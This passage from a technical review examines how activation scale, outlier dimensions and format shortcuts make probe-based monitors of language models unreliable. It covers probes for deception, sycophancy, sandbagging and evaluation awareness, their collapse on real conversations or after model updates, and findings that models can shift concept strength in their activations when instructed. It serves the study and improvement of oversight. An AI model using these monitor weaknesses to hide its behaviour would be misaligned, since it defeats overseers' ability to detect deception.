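| Deception, role-play | 0.669 | 0.654 | 0.554 | 0.706 | 0.657 |

Standardization did not prevent the decline. With mean pooling on high-stakes text, AUROC fell by 0.219 for the standardized probe and 0.225 for the unstandardized one. The probes also differ in how they obtain their weights, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of scaling. It does show that a probe can fail on new text even when no coordinate dominated its training simply because its values were large.

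The best pooling rule depended on where in the text the evidence was. In the sycophancy test, where the sycophantic reply agreed with a user's false claim, such as "18 − 12 = 5", the sycophantic and candid replies shared most of their wording and differed mainly in the last word or number. The last token worked well because it came just after that difference, while averaging over the tokens diluted it. Probes that read every token did better at judging the stakes of a conversation, which can depend on any part of it.

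The test with identical replies controls for the words and length of the scored text, which most probe studies do not. Each pair contains the same reply under two system prompts, one that makes it honest and one that makes it a lie. Four of the five probes still reached 0.95 or more. However, the set has only 54 examples, and the reply can start at different positions because the system prompts differ in length. On the larger role-play set, where honest and deceptive replies used different words, no probe exceeded 0.706.

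A monitor set to raise few false alarms would have performed much worse on real conversations than one would expect from the AUROCs. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attention probe detected 94.4% of high-stakes cases in familiar text but only 7.3% in real conversations.

McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe reached an AUROC of about 0.96 on the same conversations, compared with 0.755 here. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the larger model, with 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, explains the gap. However, they also cite McKenzie and colleagues' scores of 0.916 and 0.887 for the same kind of probe on models of those two sizes, so model size seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The studies also differed in the amount of training data and in whether they kept the template tokens.

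### Changes of scale between models

A probe can fail after a model update, even on the same text. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained last-token probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then changed the models and retested the probes. Each change was either quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, or fine-tuning with small added weight matrices. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases after quantization, depending on the method, and in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning.

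A uniform change in norm cannot explain these losses, because it would leave the AUROC unchanged. Either the directions changed, or the norms changed by different amounts for different prompts. Duan attributes the losses to a shift in the relevant direction but did not measure the norm separately.

The updated models mostly kept the information, and probes retrained on them typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. A repair without labels also worked. It runs the same prompts through both models and fits a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Duan's standard was fairly lenient, since a repair had to either recover at least half of the lost AUROC or raise the AUROC above 0.70. But the probes for personal information, which had degraded most, returned almost exactly to their original level.

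Operators should check more than the AUROC after an update. For high-stakes probes, the median loss was only 0.014 in AUROC but 11.7 percentage points in detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

A difference in scale can also confound a probe trained on activations from several models. Suppose all the deceptive examples come from a model with a typical activation norm of 200, and all the honest ones from a model with a typical norm of 20. A probe could then separate the classes by using the norm to tell the models apart, without detecting deception.

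In one experiment in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,500 small classifiers, which are not language models, and tested whether an auditor could tell when a developer had reported a classifier's response to a different input. Before training the auditor's probe, they standardized the hidden activations separately for each classifier to remove "model-specific activation scales".

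Each classifier in this experiment supplied equal numbers of honest and manipulated responses, so recognizing the classifier would not have revealed whether a response was honest or manipulated. Different scales would still have made activations hard to compare across classifiers. The correction requires a batch of activations from each new model, including those in the test set, so an auditor could not apply it to a single response from an unfamiliar model.

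### Shortcuts in the direction

Even if all hidden states had the same norm, a probe could still learn the wrong property from their directions. For example, a probe for evaluation awareness should detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, which also differ in format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026), such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 98.8% of benchmark questions and no ordinary requests as tests.

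Devbunova then had another language model rewrite ordinary requests as benchmark items, such as multiple-choice questions. The probe classified 94.5% of these rewrites as tests. Rewriting requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout, not formal language. It also classified none of the conversational test items as tests.

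Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training groups and standardized the hidden states, so neither length nor the scale of single coordinates explains the format signal. Standardization does not give every prompt the same norm, but last-token norms vary by only about 8% in this model, so the signal is probably in the direction of the hidden states.

Training a new probe on both formats in both settings reduced the error on rewritten requests from 94.5% to 7.2%, and the probe recognized all the conversational test items. However, Devbunova tested it on prompts from the same four sources as its training data. One language model had written all the benchmark-style requests, and all the conversational test items came from one dialogue dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognize the sources instead of the purpose of the prompts.

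A text can also state the behaviour that a probe is meant to detect. A system prompt may tell the model to underperform, or the model may write in its reasoning that it intends to. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* removed such text before scoring, in tests for deliberate underperformance (sandbagging), sycophancy and bias. This lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On those models, AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 (close to chance) for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in tests that kept the textual evidence.

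Goyal and colleagues found a similar dependence on wording in a separate experiment on lies by four large language models. A classifier that used only token counts from the question and the reply had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model. With full access to hidden states and the most training data, the average AUROC reached 0.99, but it fell to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in the training data. The researchers trained a separate probe for each language model, so differences in scale between models cannot explain the fall. For probes with access to hidden states, more training data slightly worsened the results on new kinds of lies on average, perhaps because the probes learned more details specific to the original kind.

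The strength of a signal can also depend on the model's instructions. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that many models can change the strength of a concept in their activations when instructed to.

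## Tests of normalization and whitening

A monitor's designer can rescale or shift hidden states before applying a probe or distance measure. The common corrections remove different parts of activation magnitude, so a correction that fixes one confound can miss another. For example, dividing by the norm cancels a factor that multiplies every coordinate, but it does little to correct for a single coordinate that is always large.

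### What each correction removes

Most corrections depend on a reference set, usually hidden states from ordinary text. Let μ be the mean of this set, and let μ_i and σ_i be the mean and standard deviation of coordinate i. The set's covariance matrix has orthogonal unit eigenvectors v_1, v_2, …, and the components of the hidden states along them are uncorrelated. The eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … are the variances along these directions. The direction of greatest variance, v_1, is the first principal component (PC1).

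| Correction | Formula | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit normalization | h / (norm of h) | Any factor common to all coordinates of a token | The proportions between coordinates, including outliers |
| One scale per layer | h / s | Differences in typical size between layers or models | All differences between tokens |
| Centering | h − μ | Values that are the same in every text | Large variation around the average |
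| Standardization | (h_i − μ_i) / σ_i | Differences in variance between coordinates | Correlations between coordinates |
| Dropping outlier dimensions | Set h_i to 0 for chosen i | Those coordinates and any content in them | All other coordinates |
| Removing top principal components | (h − μ) − Σ (v_k·(h − μ)) v_k, for k = 1 to K | The K directions of greatest variance | All other directions |
| Dropping high-norm tokens | Keep h if the norm of h − μ is below c times the median | Spikes at a few tokens | Variation among the remaining tokens |
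| Whitening | v_k·(h − μ) / √(λ_k + ε), for every k | Differences in variance and correlations | Differences in norm between tokens |
| Zipfian whitening | The same, but μ and the covariance count each word by its frequency | The same, for words as often as they occur in real text | A relation between frequency and norm |

The scale s is one number for a whole layer, such as the average norm in the reference set. The cutoff c is usually 5 to 20. With ε = 0, a whitened vector's norm equals its Mahalanobis distance from μ, so norms still differ between tokens after whitening.

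The constant ε limits how much whitening amplifies noise. If a direction has variance 0.000001, whitening without ε multiplies values along it by 1,000. The variation along such a direction may be mostly noise, but after whitening it counts as much as variation along any other direction. With ε = 0.0001, the factor falls to about 100. Another option is to whiten only the leading directions, as *Meaning Contracts* (2026) does for one of its distance measures.

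Standardization rescales each coordinate separately, so it can leave large differences in variance between directions. For example, if two coordinates with variance 1 have a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 1.9 along the direction in which they rise together and 0.1 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. Whitening would set both variances to 1.

### An example with one large coordinate

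The hidden states (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a dot product of 10,000 and each has a squared norm of 10,001, so their cosine is 0.9999, even though they differ completely in their last two coordinates. Unit normalization does not change this cosine, because the cosine already divides by both norms. If the reference average is (100, 0, 0), centering turns the two vectors into (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their cosine is 0.

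Centering is enough only if the large coordinate is nearly constant. If the mean is (100, 0, 0), centering turns (120, 1, 0) and (80, 0, 1) into (20, 1, 0) and (−20, 0, 1), whose cosine is −0.998 because the first coordinate still dominates. Standardization also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. If the standard deviations are 20, 1 and 1, the vectors become (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1), and the cosine is −0.5 because the first coordinate now counts no more than the others.

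The order of centering and normalization also matters. The hidden states (100, 1, 0) and (200, 2, 0) have the same direction, but subtracting an average of (100, 0, 0) turns them into (0, 1, 0) and (100, 2, 0), which are almost at a right angle. A "centered cosine" subtracts the average before normalizing, so it does not cancel a doubling of the norm. An operator who wants to ignore such a doubling must divide by the norm before centering.

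### Which probes the corrections affect

Standardization and whitening are linear changes, and a linear probe can undo them. Both have the form A(h − μ), where A is an invertible matrix. A probe with weights w and constant b on the corrected vectors has the score

w·A(h − μ) + b = (Aᵀw)·h + (b − w·Aμ).

Every linear probe on whitened hidden states has an exact equivalent on the original hidden states, and vice versa. If training finds the only set of weights that achieves the lowest loss, whitening does not change the probe's predictions.

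Real probes seldom meet these conditions. A linear probe on 4,096 coordinates can usually fit any labels on 1,000 training prompts perfectly, so many different probes classify the training data without error. The training method then determines which of them results. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analyse the maximum-margin probe, which has the smallest weights that keep every example at a set distance from the boundary. Gradient descent approaches this probe when the classes are separable. The sum that it minimizes is

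|w|² = Σ a_k²/λ_k,

where a_k is the change in the score when the hidden state moves by one standard deviation along v_k. A given effect on the score therefore costs less along a direction with high variance. If the standard deviations along two directions are 10 and 1, an effect of 1 needs a weight of 0.1 along the first and 1 along the second, and the squared weights are 0.01 and 1. Training can then favour the first direction even if the second is a better guide to the class. After whitening, both cost 1. The usual penalty on squared weights has the same effect when the classes are not separable.

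The corrections matter even more for a mean-difference probe, whose weight vector is the average hidden state of one class minus that of the other, because it has no training step that could compensate for scale. Suppose the class averages differ by 10 in a coordinate with standard deviation 100 and by 1 in an uncorrelated coordinate with standard deviation 0.5. The raw probe has weights 10 and 1, so its average scores for the classes differ by 101, but its scores within each class have a standard deviation of 1,000. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is 0.53. With whitened data, the probe separates the classes by two standard deviations, and the AUROC is 0.92.

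In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) point out that a mean-difference probe with a threshold halfway between the classes is Fisher's linear discriminant with the covariance matrix set to the identity. The identity is the right choice when all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated, as they are after whitening.

Unit normalization is nonlinear and irreversible. It maps h and 2h to the same vector, so a probe given only that vector cannot distinguish the two. Dropping coordinates or principal components also permanently discards information. A designer who is unsure can keep the norm as a separate input and test whether it helps.

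So far, discarding the norm has hardly reduced probe performance. Sadhu and colleagues built a mean-difference probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to detect violations of written rules, such as limits on how long a company may keep personal data. The raw projection and the version divided by the norm performed equally well. The norm alone was near chance, and text length alone had an AUROC of 0.566. Aparin and Gaintseva's tests on sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness also found little loss from discarding the norm. When Sadhu and colleagues used a single threshold across domains, their probe's false-positive rate rose to between 77% and 94%. Neither study compared false positives at a fixed threshold with and without the norm, so it is unclear whether dividing by the norm would reduce them.

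Distance measures are not trained, so any correction can change their results. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) describes choosing a measure as making an assumption about which differences are meaningful. Euclidean distance includes differences in magnitude, cosine similarity excludes them, and Mahalanobis distance relies on an assumed pattern of correlations.

### Trials on word and sentence similarity

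Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine between two hidden states. For hidden states u and v, coordinate i contributes u_i v_i/(|u||v|), and these contributions sum to the cosine. They averaged the contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In layer 11 of XLNet, a 2019 model, the mean cosine was 0.98, and a single coordinate contributed 99.6% of it. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 coordinates contributed 97%.

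These coordinates were especially sensitive to full stops and to the first position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, while pairs elsewhere averaged 0.62. Setting these coordinates to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed the models' predictions.

Timkey and van Schijndel compared corrections by averaging each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 sentences, then checking how well the cosines between words agreed with human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. Standardization worked best, improving agreement everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Centering alone helped in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier coordinates varied a great deal, as in the example with 120 and 80. Removing the top seven principal components usually worked but failed in the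 last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Replacing each value with its rank among the vector's coordinates helped in every layer, though often less than standardization. After correction, late layers matched human ratings about as well as middle layers, so the outliers had been masking information that the late layers still contained.

Later work confirmed this diagnosis in larger models but found that the correction is not always worthwhile. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 similarity measures on 19 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each model turned each sentence into one vector, and Parupudi compared the similarity scores with human ratings or labels on seven datasets. In nine models, one coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance. In GPT-2, one coordinate held 41%, and the cosine similarity between random pairs of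 sentences averaged 0.996.

On these nine models, cosine scores had an average rank correlation of 0.324 with the ratings and labels. Removing the top principal component raised this to 0.364, and removing the top ten raised it to 0.417. As a control, Parupudi removed ten random directions, which reduced the best alternative measure's advantage over cosine by 10%, compared with 87% when the top ten components were removed. On the other ten models, removing the top ten components lowered the correlation by 0.014, apparently because those components carried real information.

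For sentence similarity, the norm mostly added noise. Some measures beat cosine by an average of 0.026, and this advantage was the same after Parupudi scaled every vector to norm 1, so the norm did not explain it. The plain dot product, which uses the norm directly, did worst of all the measures, with a correlation 0.082 below that of cosine.

Normalization or whitening may improve scores on similarity tests without improving a probe's performance. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) found that the geometry of sentence vectors did not predict how well they performed on a variety of tasks. A trained probe can find a weak but useful direction that barely affects cosine similarity.

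### Raw distance and centered cosine

Centering also affects comparisons of whole prompts. In 2026, *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* measured distances between the hidden states of different prompts at each layer. Euclidean distances generally grew with depth, both for meaningful prompts and for strings of random tokens. The study attributes this mainly to growth in the norm that all prompts share. Differences between topics became visible with centered cosine distance.

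This explanation is plausible because the distance between two hidden states at a fixed angle grows in proportion to their norms, and the angle seems fairly stable. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found that the average cosine between the last hidden states of different prompts stayed around 0.2 across layers in Llama and Mistral models, and around 0.8 in Pythia.

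Centered cosine differs from Euclidean distance in two ways, centering and the removal of the norm, so comparing the two measures does not show which change revealed the topics. In Pythia, an average cosine of 0.8 suggests that all prompts share a large component, which only centering would remove.

Within a single layer, the angle also seems more informative than the distance. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of different tokens in three models. In late layers, the similarity of a model's predictions followed the angle between the hidden states much more closely than it followed the Euclidean distance. This is expected of models that normalize the last hidden state before making a prediction.

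### Counting words by their frequency

A reference average depends on how often each word enters it. Researchers who correct a table of word vectors usually count each word once, however common it is. In Zipfian whitening, Yokoi and colleagues instead weight each word by its frequency p(w):

μ = Σ p(w) w, and covariance = Σ p(w) (w − μ)(w − μ)ᵀ,

where w in the formulas also stands for the word's vector. The rest of the calculation is ordinary whitening. They tested it by averaging word vectors into sentence vectors and comparing the cosines with human similarity ratings. The table gives scores out of 100.

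| Vectors | Unchanged | Centered, words equal | Centered, by frequency | Whitened, words equal | Whitened, by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 46.17 | 45.17 | 52.25 | 52.21 | 66.92 |
| Word2vec | 56.98 | 55.85 | 58.84 | 56.03 | 66.50 |
| BERT-base | 63.75 | 64.04 | 64.82 | 60.53 | 64.91 |
| RoBERTa-base | 60.75 | 60.34 | 61.30 | 61.31 | 65.59 |

Whitening with equal weights lowered the score for BERT by 3.2 points and for word2vec by about 1 point. Whitening with frequency weights raised the score for all four models.

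GloVe and word2vec have one vector per word, while BERT and RoBERTa produce a new hidden state each time a word occurs. Common words therefore appear many times in any reference set of real text, so ordinary whitening already weights words by frequency. To weight all words equally in BERT and RoBERTa, Yokoi and colleagues had to scale each hidden state by the reciprocal of its word's frequency. A monitor that reads hidden states needs no extra weighting if its reference set is running text. A reference set built from a word list, with one example per word, would reproduce the equal weighting that hurt BERT.

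After Zipfian (frequency-weighted) whitening, a word's norm still depends on its frequency. Among the 500 most common words in GloVe, rarer words had larger norms after Zipfian whitening, but not after whitening with equal weights. To see why, suppose a common word makes up 90% of a text and has the vector (1, 0), while a rare word makes up 10% and has the vector (0, 1). The weighted average is (0.9, 0.1). After centering, the common word becomes (0.1, −0.1), with norm 0.14, and the rare word becomes (−0.9, 0.9), with norm 1.27. With equal weights, both would have norm 0.71.

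This helps with sentence similarity, because a word like "isotropy" is more informative about a sentence's subject than "the" is. It would worsen the frequency confound for a monitor that flags large norms. However, the result concerns fixed word vectors, and the norms of hidden states may behave differently.

### Whitening before training a probe

Holstege and colleagues tested whether whitening makes a probe less likely to learn a shortcut. In their simulated data, one feature reveals the true class. A second feature, five times as large, agrees with the class in 90% of training examples but only 50% of test examples. The data also contain many pure-noise features. Without whitening, the probe relied heavily on the misleading feature. For a maximum-margin probe on whitened data, they prove how much each of the two features contributes to the score when the numbers of examples and noise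 features are both very large. With the simulation's values, the true feature contributes about 0.97 and the misleading one about 0.02.

The same theorem shows how whitening can fail in small samples. The squared weights on the noise features are proportional to ψ/(ψ − 1), where ψ is the number of noise features divided by the number of examples. This factor rises from 2 at ψ = 2 to 11 at ψ = 1.1 and 101 at ψ = 1.01. When the two numbers are nearly equal, some directions have almost no variance in the sample, and whitening scales them up so much that the probe can use them to memorize labels. In simulations with 1,000 examples and 1,000 noise features, plain whitening performed poorly. A probe on 4,096 coordinates with about 4,000 training examples could have the same problem.

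To correct for sampling error, the researchers use shrinkage, which adjusts each estimated eigenvalue; using ε is a similar but cruder correction. On their real image datasets, shrinkage did slightly better than plain whitening, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Those datasets contain known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but only 56 of the 1,125 waterbirds in the training set appear on a land background. In CelebA, hair colour correlates with gender. In MultiNLI, a text dataset, negation words are more common when one sentence contradicts another. The researchers fitted penalized logistic regression probes to the final vectors of an image model or BERT, and measured each probe's accuracy on the group where it did worst, such as waterbirds on land.

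Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points compared with no correction and by 23.6 points compared with standardization, so standardization did about 10 points worse than no correction. Whitening also helped on CelebA. On MultiNLI it made no significant difference, perhaps because negation words are useful evidence for the task. Combining whitening with NeuronTune, a method that removes suspect coordinates before fitting the probe, lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points.

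These results support whitening when the misleading feature has high variance and the useful one does not. A massive activation fits this description, but a dangerous topic could also produce large differences between texts, and whitening would then weaken a real signal. The trials used image models and small text models fine-tuned for each task, so they do not show how much whitening would help a safety probe on a large language model.

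### How one direction can hide the rest

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that massive activations can make a poor reconstruction look excellent. They trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through ten models. The usual score for an SAE is the share of variance that it leaves unexplained, which is its average squared error divided by the average squared distance of the hidden states from their mean. PC1 held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in these models because of massive activations, and the SAEs reconstructed it almost perfectly. If PC1's share of the variance is p, then

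unexplained share outside PC1 ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − p).

In GPT-2, where p is about 97%, the SAE left 0.43% of the total variance unexplained but 13.7% of the variance outside PC1. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 0.04% and 32.3%. Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 "content", though some of it may not reflect meaning.

The researchers then compared several corrections. "PC1 set aside" means removing PC1 before training the SAE and adding it back to the output. "Per-token normalization" subtracts the reference average and the mean of the vector's own coordinates from each vector, then divides by the norm. They undid every correction before measuring the error. The table shows the percentage of variance outside PC1 that each SAE left unexplained.

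| Correction | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centering only | 13.7 | 22.1 | 32.3 | 19.8 |
| Per-token normalization | 13.8 | 22.2 | 47.4 | 19.5 |
| Whitening | 13.4 | 21.8 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| PC1 set aside | 13.4 | 21.9 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| Training without high-norm tokens | 7,687 | 185 | 25,329 | 2,427 |

Only Qwen, the model with the most dominant PC1, gained much from whitening or from setting PC1 aside. Per-token normalization made Qwen's result worse. A likely reason is that undoing the normalization multiplies each token's error by its norm, so small errors become large at tokens with massive activations.

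Whitening also raised Qwen's total error to 2.4 times its original value, because the SAE no longer prioritized PC1. The larger error did little harm to Qwen's predictions. When the researchers replaced Qwen's hidden states with the SAE's reconstructions, prediction loss was 2.465 with whitening and 2.505 with centering only. In GPT-2, whitening raised the loss slightly, from 4.114 to 4.136.

Delisle and Tan whitened the activations only partially, because they set ε to one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance. In Qwen, the other 3,583 directions together hold about 0.1% of the variance, so a typical one has far less variance than ε. After whitening, a direction with the average variance of these would have a variance of about 0.003, instead of 1 under full whitening. The constant ε limits noise, but when one direction dominates extremely, it also leaves much of the imbalance in place.

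The SAEs in the last row of the table were trained without tokens whose centered norm exceeded ten times the median, and they failed completely on such tokens in the test. On the remaining tokens they did about as well as the others in three of the models, but in Qwen they left 34.3% unexplained, compared with 27.8% for centering only. An operator who drops high-norm tokens in training therefore also needs to drop them when using the SAE.

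Massive activations also affect which features look important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the language model's loss rose when they removed each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start. Many combinations of features can add up to the same large PC1 component, and each training run produces a different one. With PC1 set aside, 73% to 99.5% of the top features recurred in the affected models. Without this step, a monitor built on an SAE's most important features could depend on random variation in training.

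Rescaling whole layers did not solve this problem. The researchers trained a single network on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B. With one scale for both layers, 2.7% of the top features recurred between runs, compared with 3.3% when each layer had its own scale. Setting aside the first principal component (PC1) in both layers raised the figure to 93%.

But better reconstruction did not produce better classifiers. Delisle and Tan trained probes on 20 SAE features for four text classification tasks, including sentiment and news topics. Setting PC1 aside changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model, presumably because the probes could already find the features they needed. Delisle and Tan also cite work by Saraswatula and Klindt in which whitening improved this kind of probe but made reconstruction worse. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor measure of a correction's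 usefulness for monitoring.

### Dropping tokens

Leaving out the first token is the simplest correction for massive activations, but it is enough only in some models. Delisle and Tan recalculated PC1's share of the variance with different tokens excluded, using texts of up to 128 tokens.

| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
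| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

In Llama, the correction works if the text begins with the start marker and mostly fails otherwise. In Qwen and Pythia, enough massive activations occur later in the text to keep PC1 dominant.

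A cutoff on the norm also catches these later tokens. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B-Base, cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm all removed the same 0.8% of tokens, because the gap between ordinary and extreme norms was so wide. PC1's share fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. At layer 30, cutoffs of 5 and 10 still removed 0.8%, but a cutoff of 20 removed nothing. Operators therefore need to check the cutoff at the layer they monitor. They also lose the monitor's reading at the dropped tokens, which in some models include ordinary words.

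### Matching corrections to confounds

None of these trials measured how a correction changes a safety probe's false alarms at a fixed threshold, so the matches below rest partly on arithmetic and partly on results from similarity, classification and reconstruction tasks.

| Confound | Best-supported correction | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different typical norms in different layers or models | One scale for each layer and model | Cancels a common factor exactly | Does not reduce outliers within a layer |
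| Ordinary differences in norm between tokens | Unit normalization, before any centering | Costs little accuracy in tests by Aparin and Gaintseva and by Sadhu and colleagues | Leaves outlier coordinates dominant |
| Massive activations at a few tokens | Dropping those tokens in training and in use | Cuts PC1's share to about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base | Dropping only the first token fails in several models |
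| Outlier dimensions with nearly constant values | Centering | Improves word similarity in most models that Timkey and van Schijndel tested | Fails if the values vary widely |
| Outlier dimensions with high variance | Standardization | Gives the most consistent gains in the same tests | Did worse than no correction on Waterbirds |
| Dominant directions spread over many coordinates | Whitening with shrinkage, or removing PC1 | Improves results for Holstege and colleagues and Delisle and Tan | Can remove real signal or amplify noise |
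| Word frequency, position and text length | None of these corrections | Frequency remains in the direction after unit normalization | Needs matched examples |

The properties in the last row need a different approach because they can affect any part of a hidden state. Whitening equalizes the variance of all directions, but a probe can still use a direction that correlates with word frequency if frequency helps separate the training classes. Comparing the same words at similar positions in texts of similar length keeps these properties from helping the probe separate the classes.
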